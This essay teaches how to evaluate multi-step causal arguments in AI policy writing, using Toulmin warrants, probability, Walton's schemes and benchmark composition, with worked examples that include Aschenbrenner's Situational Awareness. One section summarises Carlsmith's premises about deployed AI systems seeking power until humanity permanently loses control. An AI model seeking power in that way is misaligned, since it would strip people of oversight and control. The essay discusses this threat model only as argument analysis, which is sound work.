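# Evaluating multi-step causal arguments in AI strategy and policy writing

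## What a multi-step argument about AI and policy consists of

Writing on AI strategy concerns how governments, companies and armed forces should respond as AI grows more capable. Much of it moves in steps from a technical forecast to a claim about danger, then to a claim about what governments will do, and finally to a recommendation. Judging such an argument requires some knowledge of argumentation theory (the study of how people support claims with reasons), probability, and cause and effect. The following invented paragraph has all the usual parts.

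> AI models are getting better at finding flaws in software. Soon criminals with little training will be able to break into systems that only expert teams can break into today. Hospitals, banks and power companies will suffer more and worse attacks. Governments will not be able to ignore the damage. They should license the most capable models, because licensing will keep those models away from criminals at a price the industry and the public can afford.

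The paragraph makes five steps, which are easier to see as if-then statements:

1. Capability grows. If developers keep investing as they do now, models will become much better at finding software flaws.
2. The capability gives actors real ability. If models improve that much, criminals will be able to break into systems that are beyond them today.
3. The ability causes harm or shifts power. If criminals can break in, attacks will do more damage.
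4. Governments notice and act. If the damage rises, governments will require licences for the most capable models.
5. The action reduces the harm at acceptable cost. If governments require licences, the damage will fall by enough to justify the expense.

Each of these is a link, an inference from a stated condition to a stated result. A chain is a series of links in which each result is supposed to be the next link's starting condition, and a join is the point where the two must match. They may not match here, because link 1 ends with models that find flaws, while link 2 requires models that help a criminal use them, which is a further skill. Checking the joins and finding unstated premises is a separate task.

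A premise is a statement that a writer offers in support of another statement, the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* explains that longer arguments reach intermediate conclusions, which then serve as premises for further conclusions. "Criminals will be able to break in" is an intermediate conclusion because link 2 ends with it and link 3 starts from it.

### Evidence and warrant

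In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a way to break a single step into parts, starting from the questions a challenger might ask someone who has made a claim. In the account given in *Toulmin's Warrants* (Hitchcock, 2002), the challenger first asks what the person has to go on, and the answer is the evidence (Toulmin wrote "data", and later "grounds"). A challenger who accepts the evidence can still ask how the person gets from there to the claim. The answer is the warrant, the general reason that entitles someone to move from evidence of this kind to a claim of this kind.

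In Toulmin's own example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the evidence is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. The qualifier "generally" leaves room for the rebuttal that neither of his parents was British or that he has changed his nationality. If the challenger doubts the warrant itself, the speaker can cite the British Nationality Acts as its backing.

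Link 2 of the sample has the same parts. The claim is that criminals will gain a new ability. The evidence might be that models find more flaws in tests each year. The warrant would be something like "people who have a tool that finds flaws in tests can generally use it to break into real systems". Two obvious rebuttals are that the owners of the software might use the same tool first and repair the flaws, and that the test programs might have been much easier to attack than a bank. The backing has to come from experience with earlier tools or from trials in realistic conditions, because there is no act of parliament to cite.

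Hitchcock insists that a warrant is a rule of inference, and he objects to textbooks that treat it as a hidden premise. The distinction is useful in practice because a rule is general. The warrant about Bermuda covers Jane and Sarah as well as Harry, so a reader can test it on them. Similarly, the warrant for link 2 covers every flaw-finding tool that came before AI. If several of those tools did well in tests but made little difference to crime, the warrant is doubtful, however good the evidence about the newest model.

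Usually, more than one warrant would license a given step. Hitchcock's example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The warrant might be that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, or that anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing should be. Hitchcock asks whether any such warrant holds up, and thinks it a mistake to ask which one the writer "really" assumed. Critics have complained that in practice nobody can tell evidence from warrant. Hitchcock tried to do so for 50 arguments drawn at random from a university library's books and had trouble with only one. This is encouraging, though he already favoured the distinction he was testing.

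### Conditions, routes and probabilities

The "if" in a link can express different relations. A necessary condition must hold for the result to occur, and a sufficient condition guarantees the result. Better AI models are neither necessary nor sufficient for a rise in cyberattacks. Attacks could rise without them, for example if criminals bought tools stolen from an intelligence agency, and better models would not cause a rise if criminals could not get access to them.

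Most causes in policy arguments are of this in-between kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) describes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's 1965 account of it. On his view, a cause is at least an indispensable part of a package of conditions. The whole package is enough to produce the effect, but the part alone is not, and other packages could have produced the effect too. In the sample, the package is capable models, criminals with access to them, and software that its owners have not repaired. Any other package that would produce the attacks is an alternative route, meaning another way for the conclusion to come true when a link in the stated chain fails. Refuting link 2 therefore removes this writer's reason for expecting a rise in attacks, but it does not show that attacks will stay level.

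The same entry distinguishes a reason why something is so from a reason for thinking that it is so. "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar" might be true because Lambert makes seminars good, or because he is good at picking which ones to attend. A causal link needs the first kind of reason. If hospitals are buying more security software, attacks have probably risen. But the purchases do not cause the attacks, so a government would not prevent any attacks by banning the purchases.

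Hardly any link in an AI strategy argument is certain, so each link's strength is best expressed as a conditional probability, P(B|A), which is the probability of B if A is true. For link 3, this is the probability that damage rises if criminals can break in. That probability may be high even when it is doubtful that criminals can break in, so a writer can defend link 3 very well and still have a weak chain.

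The claim that all five results will come about is a conjunction, so it can never be more probable than any one of its parts. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). A reader who gives governments a 30% chance of requiring licences cannot give the whole story more than 30%, however solid the rest of it is. Working out how far below 30% it falls means multiplying the conditional probabilities, which has its own difficulties. The 30% limit applies to the whole story, not to each of its predictions. "Attacks will rise" can be much more probable than the full chain, because attacks could also rise through the alternative routes.

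### Serial, linked and convergent support

Argumentation theorists distinguish three ways in which premises can fit together, and an objection to a single premise does different damage in each.

In a serial structure, each step depends on the one before it. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, trace the idea to Monroe Beardsley, who in 1950 described an argument containing a statement that is both a conclusion and a reason for a further conclusion. The five links have this form. When one fails, the later links lose their support but the earlier ones are unaffected. If link 2 fails, the writer has no reason left to expect the harm or the government's reaction to it, but models may still be improving as described in link 1. If link 4 fails and governments do nothing, the forecast of harm is unaffected. Link 5 can also still hold as a conditional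 claim, since licensing might still work if a government enacted it.

Linked premises support a conclusion only when taken together. Link 2 needs at least three: that models can find flaws worth exploiting, that criminals can get the models, and that the software's owners will not repair the flaws first. If any one of these is removed, the other two give no reason to expect that criminals will gain anything. Strong support for one premise also cannot make up for weak support for another. For example, more test results can strengthen the first premise, but they are not evidence that criminals have access to the models.

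Convergent premises are independent reasons for the same claim. Suppose a writer says that criminals already use AI, and cites police files, incident reports from security firms and a survey of people who defend networks. If the survey turns out to be worthless, the case is weaker, but the files and reports still support the claim. *Using Argument Types* (2002) calls this kind of support cumulative. If the people surveyed were only repeating what they had read in the incident reports, however, the survey and the reports would not be independent, and one error in the reports would damage both.

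It can be hard to tell linked premises from convergent ones. In a standard example, someone concludes that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down, and the premises can reasonably be read either way. The usual test is to remove a premise and see how much support is left. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, reviews five versions of this test, which differ on whether to treat the removed premise as false or only as unproved, and on whether to ask if all support vanishes or if too little remains. Yu objects that such tests confuse how an argument fits together with how good it is. For example, the argument that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install gives two separate reasons, but both are false, so removing one leaves no support and the test classes them as linked.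 Yu would instead look at how many recognised patterns of inference the argument can fit. A simpler remedy for someone reading a policy paper seems to be to suppose for a moment that the remaining premises are true and ask what they would then support.

Published arguments mix the structures. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

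1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with very damaging results.
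5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith states each premise after the first as conditional on the ones before it, but only parts of the list form a causal chain. For example, the incentives in premise 2 do not cause the difficulty in premise 3, which is technical. Assuming a premise is weaker than claiming it as a cause, and a reader who confuses the two will look for mechanisms that Carlsmith never proposed. Carlsmith also notes that this is only one version of the worry, so his estimate for the six premises together (about 5% at first, above 10% a year later) leaves out the alternative routes.

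### What will happen, what would happen if, and what should be done

The sample paragraph contains three kinds of conclusion without distinguishing them. "Hospitals will suffer more attacks" is a prediction. "Licensing will keep those models away from criminals" compares a future with licences to one without. "They should license" is a recommendation.

Statisticians distinguish between predicting an outcome, estimating the effect of a policy and deciding which policy to adopt. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) separates prediction from counterfactual prediction, which concerns how the world would be if something about it had been different. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) adds decision and treats all of these tasks as mathematically distinct, even where they share the same data. Let Y be the damage from attacks and X everything known today.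 A prediction estimates E[Y|X], the expected damage given what is known. The effect of licensing is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average difference between the damage with licences and the damage without them. A decision picks the option with the lowest expected loss, which has to include both the damage and the cost of licensing, weighted by how much people mind each. A forecaster could predict Y correctly every year without knowing how much licences change it. If attacks fell after licensing began, they might have fallen anyway because companies had repaired their software.

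The sample's forecast of harm applies only to a world without licences, so if governments act early and the policy works, the harm will not appear and the forecast will seem wrong. Link 4 is ambiguous. A writer who believes that governments will license models regardless of what anyone writes has little need to urge them to. But if governments will act only under pressure, link 4 is doubtful as a prediction, and the recommendation has to rest on the expected harm and on link 5.

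Hambrick published a scheme in 1974 for how a policy argument gets from cause and effect to a recommendation, which Gasper (1996), in *Analysing Policy Arguments*, arranges in three stages. The first establishes that an action would have a certain impact. The second adds the value premise that the impact is worth having, which turns an if-then claim into a claim about means and ends. The third tests the result by examining whether the action is feasible, whether it suits this time and place, what else it would do, and whether some alternative would do better. For the sample, that means asking whether a government can license a model developed abroad, whether licensing would take useful tools away from defenders, and whether spending the same money on repairs would prevent more attacks. Carlsmith estimates a risk but expressly leaves aside what could be done to lower it, so a reader who accepts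 his estimate does not yet have a policy.

### Why AI strategy relies on chains

A city choosing a speed limit can look at what happened in other cities. There is almost no such record for licensing the most capable AI models, and the danger that licensing is meant to prevent is itself partly new. The evidence is also scattered across fields: computer science for link 1, security research and criminology for links 2 and 3, political science for link 4, and economics and law for link 5. A chain lets a writer combine findings from these fields into one case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science with guidance from more than 100 experts but does not make specific policy recommendations.

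Anyone who acts before the outcomes are known has to reason forward from existing evidence, usually in several steps. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the same phrase.

People disagree about how much to rely on such reasoning. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote a range of writers who want a high standard of evidence before new AI policy. Two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from human-level AI. Casper and colleagues reply that a good record can mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before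 the launch that destroyed it. They add that the available evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure and facts that companies choose to disclose.

The two camps disagree less than the quotations suggest. Casper and colleagues mainly want regulation that produces evidence, and one of the articles they criticise recommends a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". A duty to report incidents commits a government to rather little, so a fairly weak chain of argument might justify it, but the licences in the sample would need a stronger one.

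## Writing out the missing steps and checking that they join

Writers rarely state every premise their conclusion needs. They leave out what seems obvious, and sometimes what would be hard to defend. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme. To judge one, a reader must first write down the missing premise. This takes some care, because it is easy to make the argument much better or much worse.

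### Working backwards from the conclusion

The usual method starts at the end, because the conclusion determines which premises matter. The reader writes out the conclusion as exactly as the text allows and asks what would have to be true for it to follow. If the writer has stated that premise, the reader asks the same about it, and so on back to the evidence. If not, the reader supplies the premise and labels it as an addition. For the second link of the invented paragraph on licensing, the result might look like this:

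1. AI models are getting better at finding flaws in software. (stated)
2. Criminals with little training will have the use of these models, or of others about as good. (added)
3. The models will also turn some of the flaws into working attacks, or guide a criminal through doing so. (added)
4. In some systems that only expert teams can break into today, the owners will not have repaired the flaws by then. (added)
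5. So criminals with little training will be able to break into some of those systems. (stated, except for "some of")

Each addition should be the weakest claim that makes the step work and is still general enough to check against cases outside the argument. Premise 4 could have been "owners never repair flaws in time". That is easy to refute, but refuting it would not affect the writer's case, which requires only that some systems remain unrepaired. The weakest possible addition is "if models find more flaws, criminals will be able to break into more systems", but this only repeats the step as an if-then sentence, so nobody could test it separately.

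The labels matter when someone objects to the argument. Showing that models cannot turn flaws into attacks refutes premise 3, but the writer never stated that premise. A different premise might support the same step, such as that criminals already own other software that turns flaws into attacks. The link is doubtful only if every premise that could support it is doubtful.

### Questions to ask of a causal link

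The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of argument, which he called schemes, and attached to each a set of critical questions. Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker (2017), in *Causal Argument*, set out his scheme for arguing from cause to effect: A generally leads to B, A is present in this case, and so B will follow in this case. Each line may have "might" in place of "will". Because of the word "generally", the conclusion stands only until someone finds an exception. Walton's questions are where to look for one:

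1. How strong is the generalisation that A leads to B?
2. Is the evidence for the generalisation good enough?
3. Could other factors interfere with the effect in this case?

Researchers now use such questions to get software to criticise arguments. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) turns the third into a template with blanks for the events, and the paraphrase in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) adds the question of whether the link rests only on correlation. For link 3 of the sample, the questions are how often break-ins have led to serious damage, what records show it, and whether backups or quick police work would limit the damage this time. The correlation question is whether damage rose in the past because criminals had better tools or because more businesses had moved online.

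Writers of policy arguments seldom answer these questions in advance. Arthur Hastings, whose 1962 dissertation began this line of work, noticed that they rarely defend their causal generalisations. His example was "if the government nationalised industries, poor planning would follow", which he said had "many elements with varying probabilities". Hahn and colleagues also report a study of ordinary texts in which 78.2% of arguments for a causal claim cited a mechanism, as in "His anger caused the accident. It affected his concentration." Citing a mechanism makes a claim easier to believe, but it also replaces one link with two. The speaker needs evidence both that anger harms concentration and that poor concentration caused this accident.

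Some scholars dispute that Walton's schemes are complete. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, describes them as enthymemes themselves. *Is Argument From Cause to Effect Really Defeasible?* (2023) argues that under certain conditions the causal scheme can be rebuilt as a deductive argument, one in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. For a long chain, it seems better to do this where possible and write "nothing will interfere" as a premise of its own. A reader can then attach evidence or a probability to it, and is less likely to forget it than a separate critical question.

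### How much speakers leave unsaid

There is some evidence on how often people skip steps when they argue about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is an interview show whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then independently broke each summary into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their versions and decided on the final one. As in the method described above, the models also added the premises that a speaker would need in order to be coherent, and marked them as implicit.

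Of the resulting 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 76% had a supporting argument with at least one implicit premise. Factual premises made up 40.9% of all premises and causal ones 28.4%. Speakers left only 9.1% of factual premises and 4.9% of forecasts implicit, compared with 32.3% of causal premises, 39.7% of definitions and 42.5% of evaluative premises, which concern what is good or bad.

Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists to see where their reasoning first diverged. On existential risk, 28.6% of the two sides' premises were causal, but 40.1% of their independent disagreements were. The difference was in the same direction in the debates about jobs and about AI companions. A reader checking for missing steps should probably look for causal ones early, since speakers often leave them out and their opponents often reject them.

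The exact percentages are less reliable. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they worked from the summaries, so they could not have caught errors made in summarising. The share of implicit premises also depends on how many the models added to each argument, and another analyst might add more or fewer.

A podcast also cannot show how often policy papers skip steps, because a guest talking to a host who knows the field can leave out things that an editor or referee would ask for. One person chose all the guests, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI policy. The study does not assess whether anyone's premises are true, and it cannot distinguish between a speaker who thinks a value judgement is too obvious to mention and one who would rather not discuss it.

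### From trend lines to a state project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that begins with graphs of computing power and arrives at a government-run AI project. The table below reconstructs its central chain from two parts, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* and *IV. The Project*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which for now can mean AI that does most mental work as well as people do.

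| Step | Source and wording |
|---|---|
| 1. Computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms each keep growing about tenfold every two years. | Stated: "we should expect the trend to continue" |
| 2. By 2027, models can do the work of an AI researcher. | Stated: "strikingly plausible" |
| 3. Such models speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows soon after. | Stated, with an "if" in the first part |
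| 4. Superintelligence decides wars. | Stated: "potentially decisive", later "utterly decisive" |
| 5. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree that all this is near. | Stated: "a consensus will form" |
| 6. Officials conclude that private companies cannot be left in charge. | Stated: "I'm sure" |
| 7. Officials who think so have the money, the legal powers and the time to act by 2028. | Added |
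| 8. The US government has some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. | Stated: "we'll get" |

Aschenbrenner states the early steps cautiously. He says that another jump in ability "very well could take us to AGI", and warns that progress might stall if developers run out of data. The growth rates in step 1 give a 10,000-fold increase over four years, but he expects about 100,000-fold, which needs something extra, such as the larger computing cluster that he calls plausible.

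Aschenbrenner's argument moves from "could" in the first part to "will" in the fourth. *IV. The Project* opens with the prediction that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", which he calls "not normative, but descriptive". He supports it with two historical parallels, the sudden response to Covid in March 2020 and the Manhattan Project. These may show that governments move fast once a threat is obvious, but they do not make AGI any more likely to arrive on time. Under Walton's scheme, premises about what might happen can support only a conclusion about what might happen.

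There are two fair ways to repair this. One is to read the prediction as conditional, so that a state project will follow if AGI is visibly close by 2027. Aschenbrenner comes near to this when he admits that "a lot depends on when and how consensus forms". The other is to start from step 5, which concerns what officials believe. Officials could become convinced that AGI is near and start a project even if they were wrong, or a theft of secrets could alarm them. This route reaches step 8 without requiring step 2 to be true, but it needs some other reason to expect the belief by 2028.

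Aschenbrenner also leaves out a premise between the claim that the country needs a state AGI project and the claim that it will have one. He argues that the project is necessary for security against spies, a proper chain of command, safety, and managing other countries. On security, Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, quotes his forecast that China's ruling party would obtain the most important American discoveries about AGI within one or two years. His reasons are mostly convergent, so the case could survive the loss of one, but all of them assume that AGI is close. They also support only the claim of need, yet he writes that the AGI effort "will need to be, will be" a defence project. The unstated premise is that governments end up doing what is necessary, which is hard to reconcile with his own description of Washington as "infamously dysfunctional".

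Critics at the time concentrated on the first few steps. An August 2024 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found "several load-bearing leaps of faith" in the case for AGI this decade. The table suggests that the later steps needed at least as much attention. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of the technical predictions it examined were on track, but the laboratories had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, although some of the deadlines had not yet passed.

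### Sound links that do not make a chain

A chain can fail even when each link has good evidence behind it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, examines claims that people assemble from separate studies of AI systems. For example, one study finds that a model does well on a benchmark (a standard test), another finds that lawyers catch most of the errors in AI drafts, and someone concludes that the finished legal work will be good. Reynolds states the problem as a non-composition principle:

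Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Even when each of two causal links has enough support for its intended use, the chain that runs from the first link to the second may still lack enough support for the use somebody wants to make of it.

Reynolds checks each join by describing both sides of it under five headings:

- **Object:** what was evaluated. A model on its own, a model connected to a legal database, and a memo that a lawyer has corrected are three different objects.
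- **Population:** the rule for which cases count, such as exam questions or a firm's real requests.
- **Conditions:** the circumstances, including the prompts, the tools and the instructions to reviewers.
- **Outcome:** what the study recorded, such as correct answers, errors in drafts or losses to clients.
- **Period:** the version of the system and the span of time that the claim covers.

Where the two sides differ, the writer needs separate evidence that the difference is harmless or that one thing predicts the other. Reynolds gives an example with hypothetical figures. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the materials. Lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that finds its own materials. Both findings could be true while one memo in five omits a case that decides the issue, because the first study didn't test searching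 and the second counted only fabricated citations. Multiplying 90% by 99% would not give a meaningful figure.

A similar gap has appeared in practice. Reynolds cites a 2025 study in which Magesh and colleagues evaluated legal research tools. The tools' makers had advertised that they were free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because they searched trusted databases. The study found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

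Two links that match on all five headings must still meet two further requirements. Their assumptions must be compatible, including assumptions about any factor that changes how strongly a cause works. The argument must also carry uncertainty from one link to the next and account for any dependence between their evidence. If the studies supporting the two links used the same test items or closely related models, one mistake could affect both.

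The first of these requirements is easier to see with some mathematics. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether the memo still has a defect after a lawyer has reviewed it. For a single target population,

P(Z|B) = Σ P(Z|D=d, B) × P(D=d|B), summed over the possible values d of D.

The first study estimates P(D|B) and the second estimates P(Z|D). But the formula uses P(Z|D,B), the chance of a final defect given both the draft and the score. We can safely use P(Z|D) instead if the score doesn't help us predict a defect in the final memo once we know whether the draft was defective.

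Suppose two systems draft 200 memos each. The low-scoring system produces 90 defective drafts, mostly with invented citations, and lawyers catch 88 of them. The high-scoring system produces 10, mostly with important cases missing, and lawyers catch 2. The overall catch rate is 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that 9 defective drafts remain from the low-scoring system and 1 from the high-scoring system. The actual numbers are 2 and 8, so the prediction ranks the systems in the wrong order, even though both studies were accurate and every heading matched.

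One could object that "defect" was too coarse a category, and that separating omissions from invented citations would have shown that the outcomes did not match. Reynolds accepts this and regards the finer description as a repair. But this means the audit is limited by the user's knowledge of which distinctions matter. Someone can fill in all five headings and still have poor evidence under each. Reynolds also says the audit still needs testing, for instance by comparing the decisions of evaluators who use it with those of evaluators who do not.

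### Composition, convergence and replacement

Two studies that seem to belong together can be related in three ways. In composition, the result of one is the starting point of the next, as a chain requires. In convergence, they separately support the same claim. In replacement, direct evidence about the case of interest makes the earlier link unnecessary. Reynolds suggests asking whether the later claim would still have support if the earlier study did not exist. If it would, the relation may be convergence or replacement.

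His main example is an employment-law group in Ontario considering an AI research assistant. The developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for the underlying model. The group runs its own trial on past requests, 200 about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get. Lawyers review every memo. The group will accept the assistant for a type of request only if no untraceable citation survives review and the group can be confident that fewer than 3% of the final memos are defective.

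Reynolds made up the results to show the possible outcomes of the audit. On termination clauses, 1 of the 200 memos is defective after review, which meets the standard. When the testers add irrelevant cases to the search results, 2 are defective and the upper limit of the estimated defect rate is 3.11%, so it is unclear whether the assistant meets the standard. On notice periods, 18 are defective and two untraceable citations remain, so the assistant fails.

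The trial justifies using the same version of the assistant, with the same review, for ordinary termination-clause requests. It does not confirm the developer's claim about legal reasoning, because the group tested only one product, and a single score cannot show whether higher scores go with fewer defects. The case for using the assistant now rests on the trial instead of the benchmark. Citing both as "a strong benchmark confirmed by local testing" would assume a link between benchmark scores and defects that the trial has not shown.

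### Auditing the joins in the sample

Reynolds designed the audit for empirical studies, but the five headings also work for forecasts if one writes down what each forecast is about. Links 1 and 2 of the sample already differ in one way, because finding a flaw is not the same as using it. The table compares the evidence a writer would probably have for link 1 with what link 2 needs, to show any other differences.

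| Heading | Evidence for link 1 | What link 2 needs |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A developer's newest model with expert testers | A model that a criminal with little training can get and operate |
| Population | Test programs with known flaws | Live systems that only expert teams can break into today |
| Conditions | No defenders and a generous computing budget | Active defenders, a small budget and possibly the developer's own safeguards |
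| Outcome | Flaws found | Systems broken into |
| Period | The date of the test | Some months later, when owners may have used the same model to make repairs |

All five differ, so the writer needs to justify the inference across each difference. A trial in which novices attack realistic, defended systems with a publicly available model would provide most of that justification at once. Police records of untrained criminals using AI to break into hospitals would replace links 1 and 2 as evidence for a present danger, and the rest of the argument could start from there. But those records would not show that the danger will grow as models improve.

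The join between links 2 and 3 looks better, since link 2 ends with criminals who can break in and link 3 starts with them. But criminals who can break in may not do so, and the evidence on damage raises the problem with P(Z|D). Past records show the average damage from a successful break-in. If expert teams carried out most of those break-ins, they may have picked the most valuable targets and known how to exploit them. Novices with AI might do less damage per attack, or more if they broke things by accident. The writer needs an estimate of the damage from a successful break-in by these novices, which the past average doesn't provide.

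Link 4 ends with governments requiring licences, so link 5 has to start from those same licences. A government under pressure might pass a law that covers only large domestic companies. If link 5 assumes a scheme that also covers foreign models and models that anyone can download, the two links concern different policies, even if the writer calls both "licensing". Evidence that the broader scheme would work then doesn't support the one governments are likely to adopt.

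### Words that change meaning at a join

Two steps in an argument can seem to connect when they don't, because they share a word but use it in different senses. Logicians call this equivocation. A reader can check for it by replacing the word in each step with what it means there and seeing whether the second step still follows from the first.

The term "AGI" often changes meaning between steps. In the first part of *Situational Awareness*, it means models that can do the work of an AI researcher, or that are "as smart as PhDs or experts" and work alongside people. In the fourth part, the development of AGI belongs in a category "more like nukes than the internet". With these definitions written in, a short version of the argument is that models may soon do the work of an AI researcher, and governments take control of technologies that resemble nuclear weapons, so governments will take control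 of AI. The two premises do not connect. Aschenbrenner connects them in steps 3 and 4 of the reconstruction, so he is not simply confusing two meanings. But someone who quotes only his date for AGI and his prediction of a state project will probably leave those steps out, and the repeated word makes the omission hard to notice.

The word "superintelligence" has had a similar problem since 29 September 2026, when a US executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. The official term therefore covers all AI, while in strategy writing superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every important field.

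On the same day, President Trump and AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A writer could argue that superintelligence would upset the military balance, that the US government has an accord on Super Intelligence, and that the government must therefore be preparing for the upset. Once the writer fills in the definitions, the second premise is only that the government has an accord on AI. The title is not evidence that anyone in the government expects machines to surpass people. That evidence would have to come from officials' statements or the commitments themselves. A company lawyer could make the opposite mistake by dismissing a federal notice about "Super Intelligence" as speculation about the distant future, and so miss a rule that applies to software the company already sells.

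## When A leads to B and B to C but A does not lead to C

A causal chain can fail even when both links are true and B means exactly the same thing in each. A breakthrough in AI might make incidents more likely, and incidents might make regulation more likely, while the breakthrough makes regulation less likely overall. This can happen when the first event also affects the last in a way the chain leaves out.

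### The dog bite and the boulder

A relation is transitive if it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "friend of" is not. The philosopher David Lewis built transitivity into his 1973 theory of causation, in which the first event in a chain always counts as a cause of the last if each later event depends on the one before it.

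Michael McDermott gave a well-known counterexample in *Redundant Causation* (1995). A dog bites off a right-handed man's right forefinger. The next day the man wants to set off a bomb, so he presses the button with his left forefinger, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left forefinger, and pressing with his left forefinger caused the explosion. But the bite doesn't seem to have caused the explosion, since without the bite he would have pressed the button with his right one.

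The two causal steps may not connect here. The bite explains why he used his left hand, but the explosion depended only on someone pressing the button. L. A. Paul defended transitivity along these lines in 2000, arguing that causes and effects are aspects of events rather than whole events.

This defence doesn't work so well for a case from Christopher Hitchcock's *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001). A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder didn't save his life. The two links connect properly, because the same act of ducking is the effect in the first and the cause in the second. But the boulder affects the hiker's survival in two ways. It threatens to kill him, and it prompts the movement that removes the threat.

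In *Causation as Influence* (2000), Lewis accepted the odd conclusion that the first event in such cases is a cause of the last. He thought we resist saying so because events of that kind usually work against such a result. In *Causation and the Price of Transitivity* (2000), Ned Hall kept transitivity but gave up the assumption that an event always causes whatever depends on it. Ducking only blocked something that would have killed the hiker, and if that does not count as causing his survival, the case contains no causal chain.

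Policy arguments can mostly avoid this dispute, because a government deciding whether to do A needs to know what difference A would make to C. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the hiker would have survived without the boulder. A can make a difference to B, and B to C, without A making a difference to C. The pattern in the boulder example is also common in writing about AI. Even if a danger prompts a response and the response makes people safer, they may be no safer than they would have been without the danger.

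### The same failure with probabilities

Learning that an animal is a penguin makes it more likely that it is a bird, and learning that an animal is a bird makes it more likely that it can fly. But penguins can't fly, so probabilistic support is not transitive either.

The following invented figures show how this could affect an argument about AI. A is a sudden jump in AI capability, B is a serious incident, and C is new regulation.

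| | Chance of an incident | Chance of regulation after an incident | Chance of regulation without an incident | Overall chance of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| No jump | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.38 |

The last column is a weighted average of the two before it. With a jump it is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28, and without one it is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38.

Both links hold, since a jump triples the chance of an incident and an incident makes regulation much more likely in either row. But the jump lowers the overall chance of regulation by 10 percentage points, because it also affects governments directly. For example, ministers might fear that regulation would make their country lose its new lead. If the chance of an incident stayed at 0.2, this direct effect would lower the chance of regulation from 0.38 to 0.16. The additional incidents then raise it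 by 12 points, to 0.28. A writer who thought only about incidents would predict a 12-point rise.

Germund Hesslow described a real medical case with this structure in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause blood clots too. Whether the pill raises or lowers a woman's overall risk of clots depends partly on how likely she would be to become pregnant without it.

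### When the effects do carry through

Tomoji Shogenji, in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003), proved that support passes from A to C if B screens off A from C. This means that once we know whether B happened, finding out whether A happened tells us nothing more about C:

P(C|A,B) = P(C|B) and P(C|A,¬B) = P(C|¬B)

The symbol ¬B means B does not happen. In the table, B does not screen off A, because the chance of regulation after an incident is 0.4 with a jump and 0.7 without one. The two systems that drafted legal memos failed the same condition, because the benchmark score still helped predict a final defect once the draft was known to be defective.

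The condition is stricter than it needs to be. William Roche showed in 2012 that support still carries through from A to C if, once we know whether B happened, A does not make C less likely. So a reader only needs to look for other routes by which A makes C less likely.

When B does screen off A, the effects of the links multiply:

P(C|A) − P(C|¬A) = [P(B|A) − P(B|¬A)] × [P(C|B) − P(C|¬B)]

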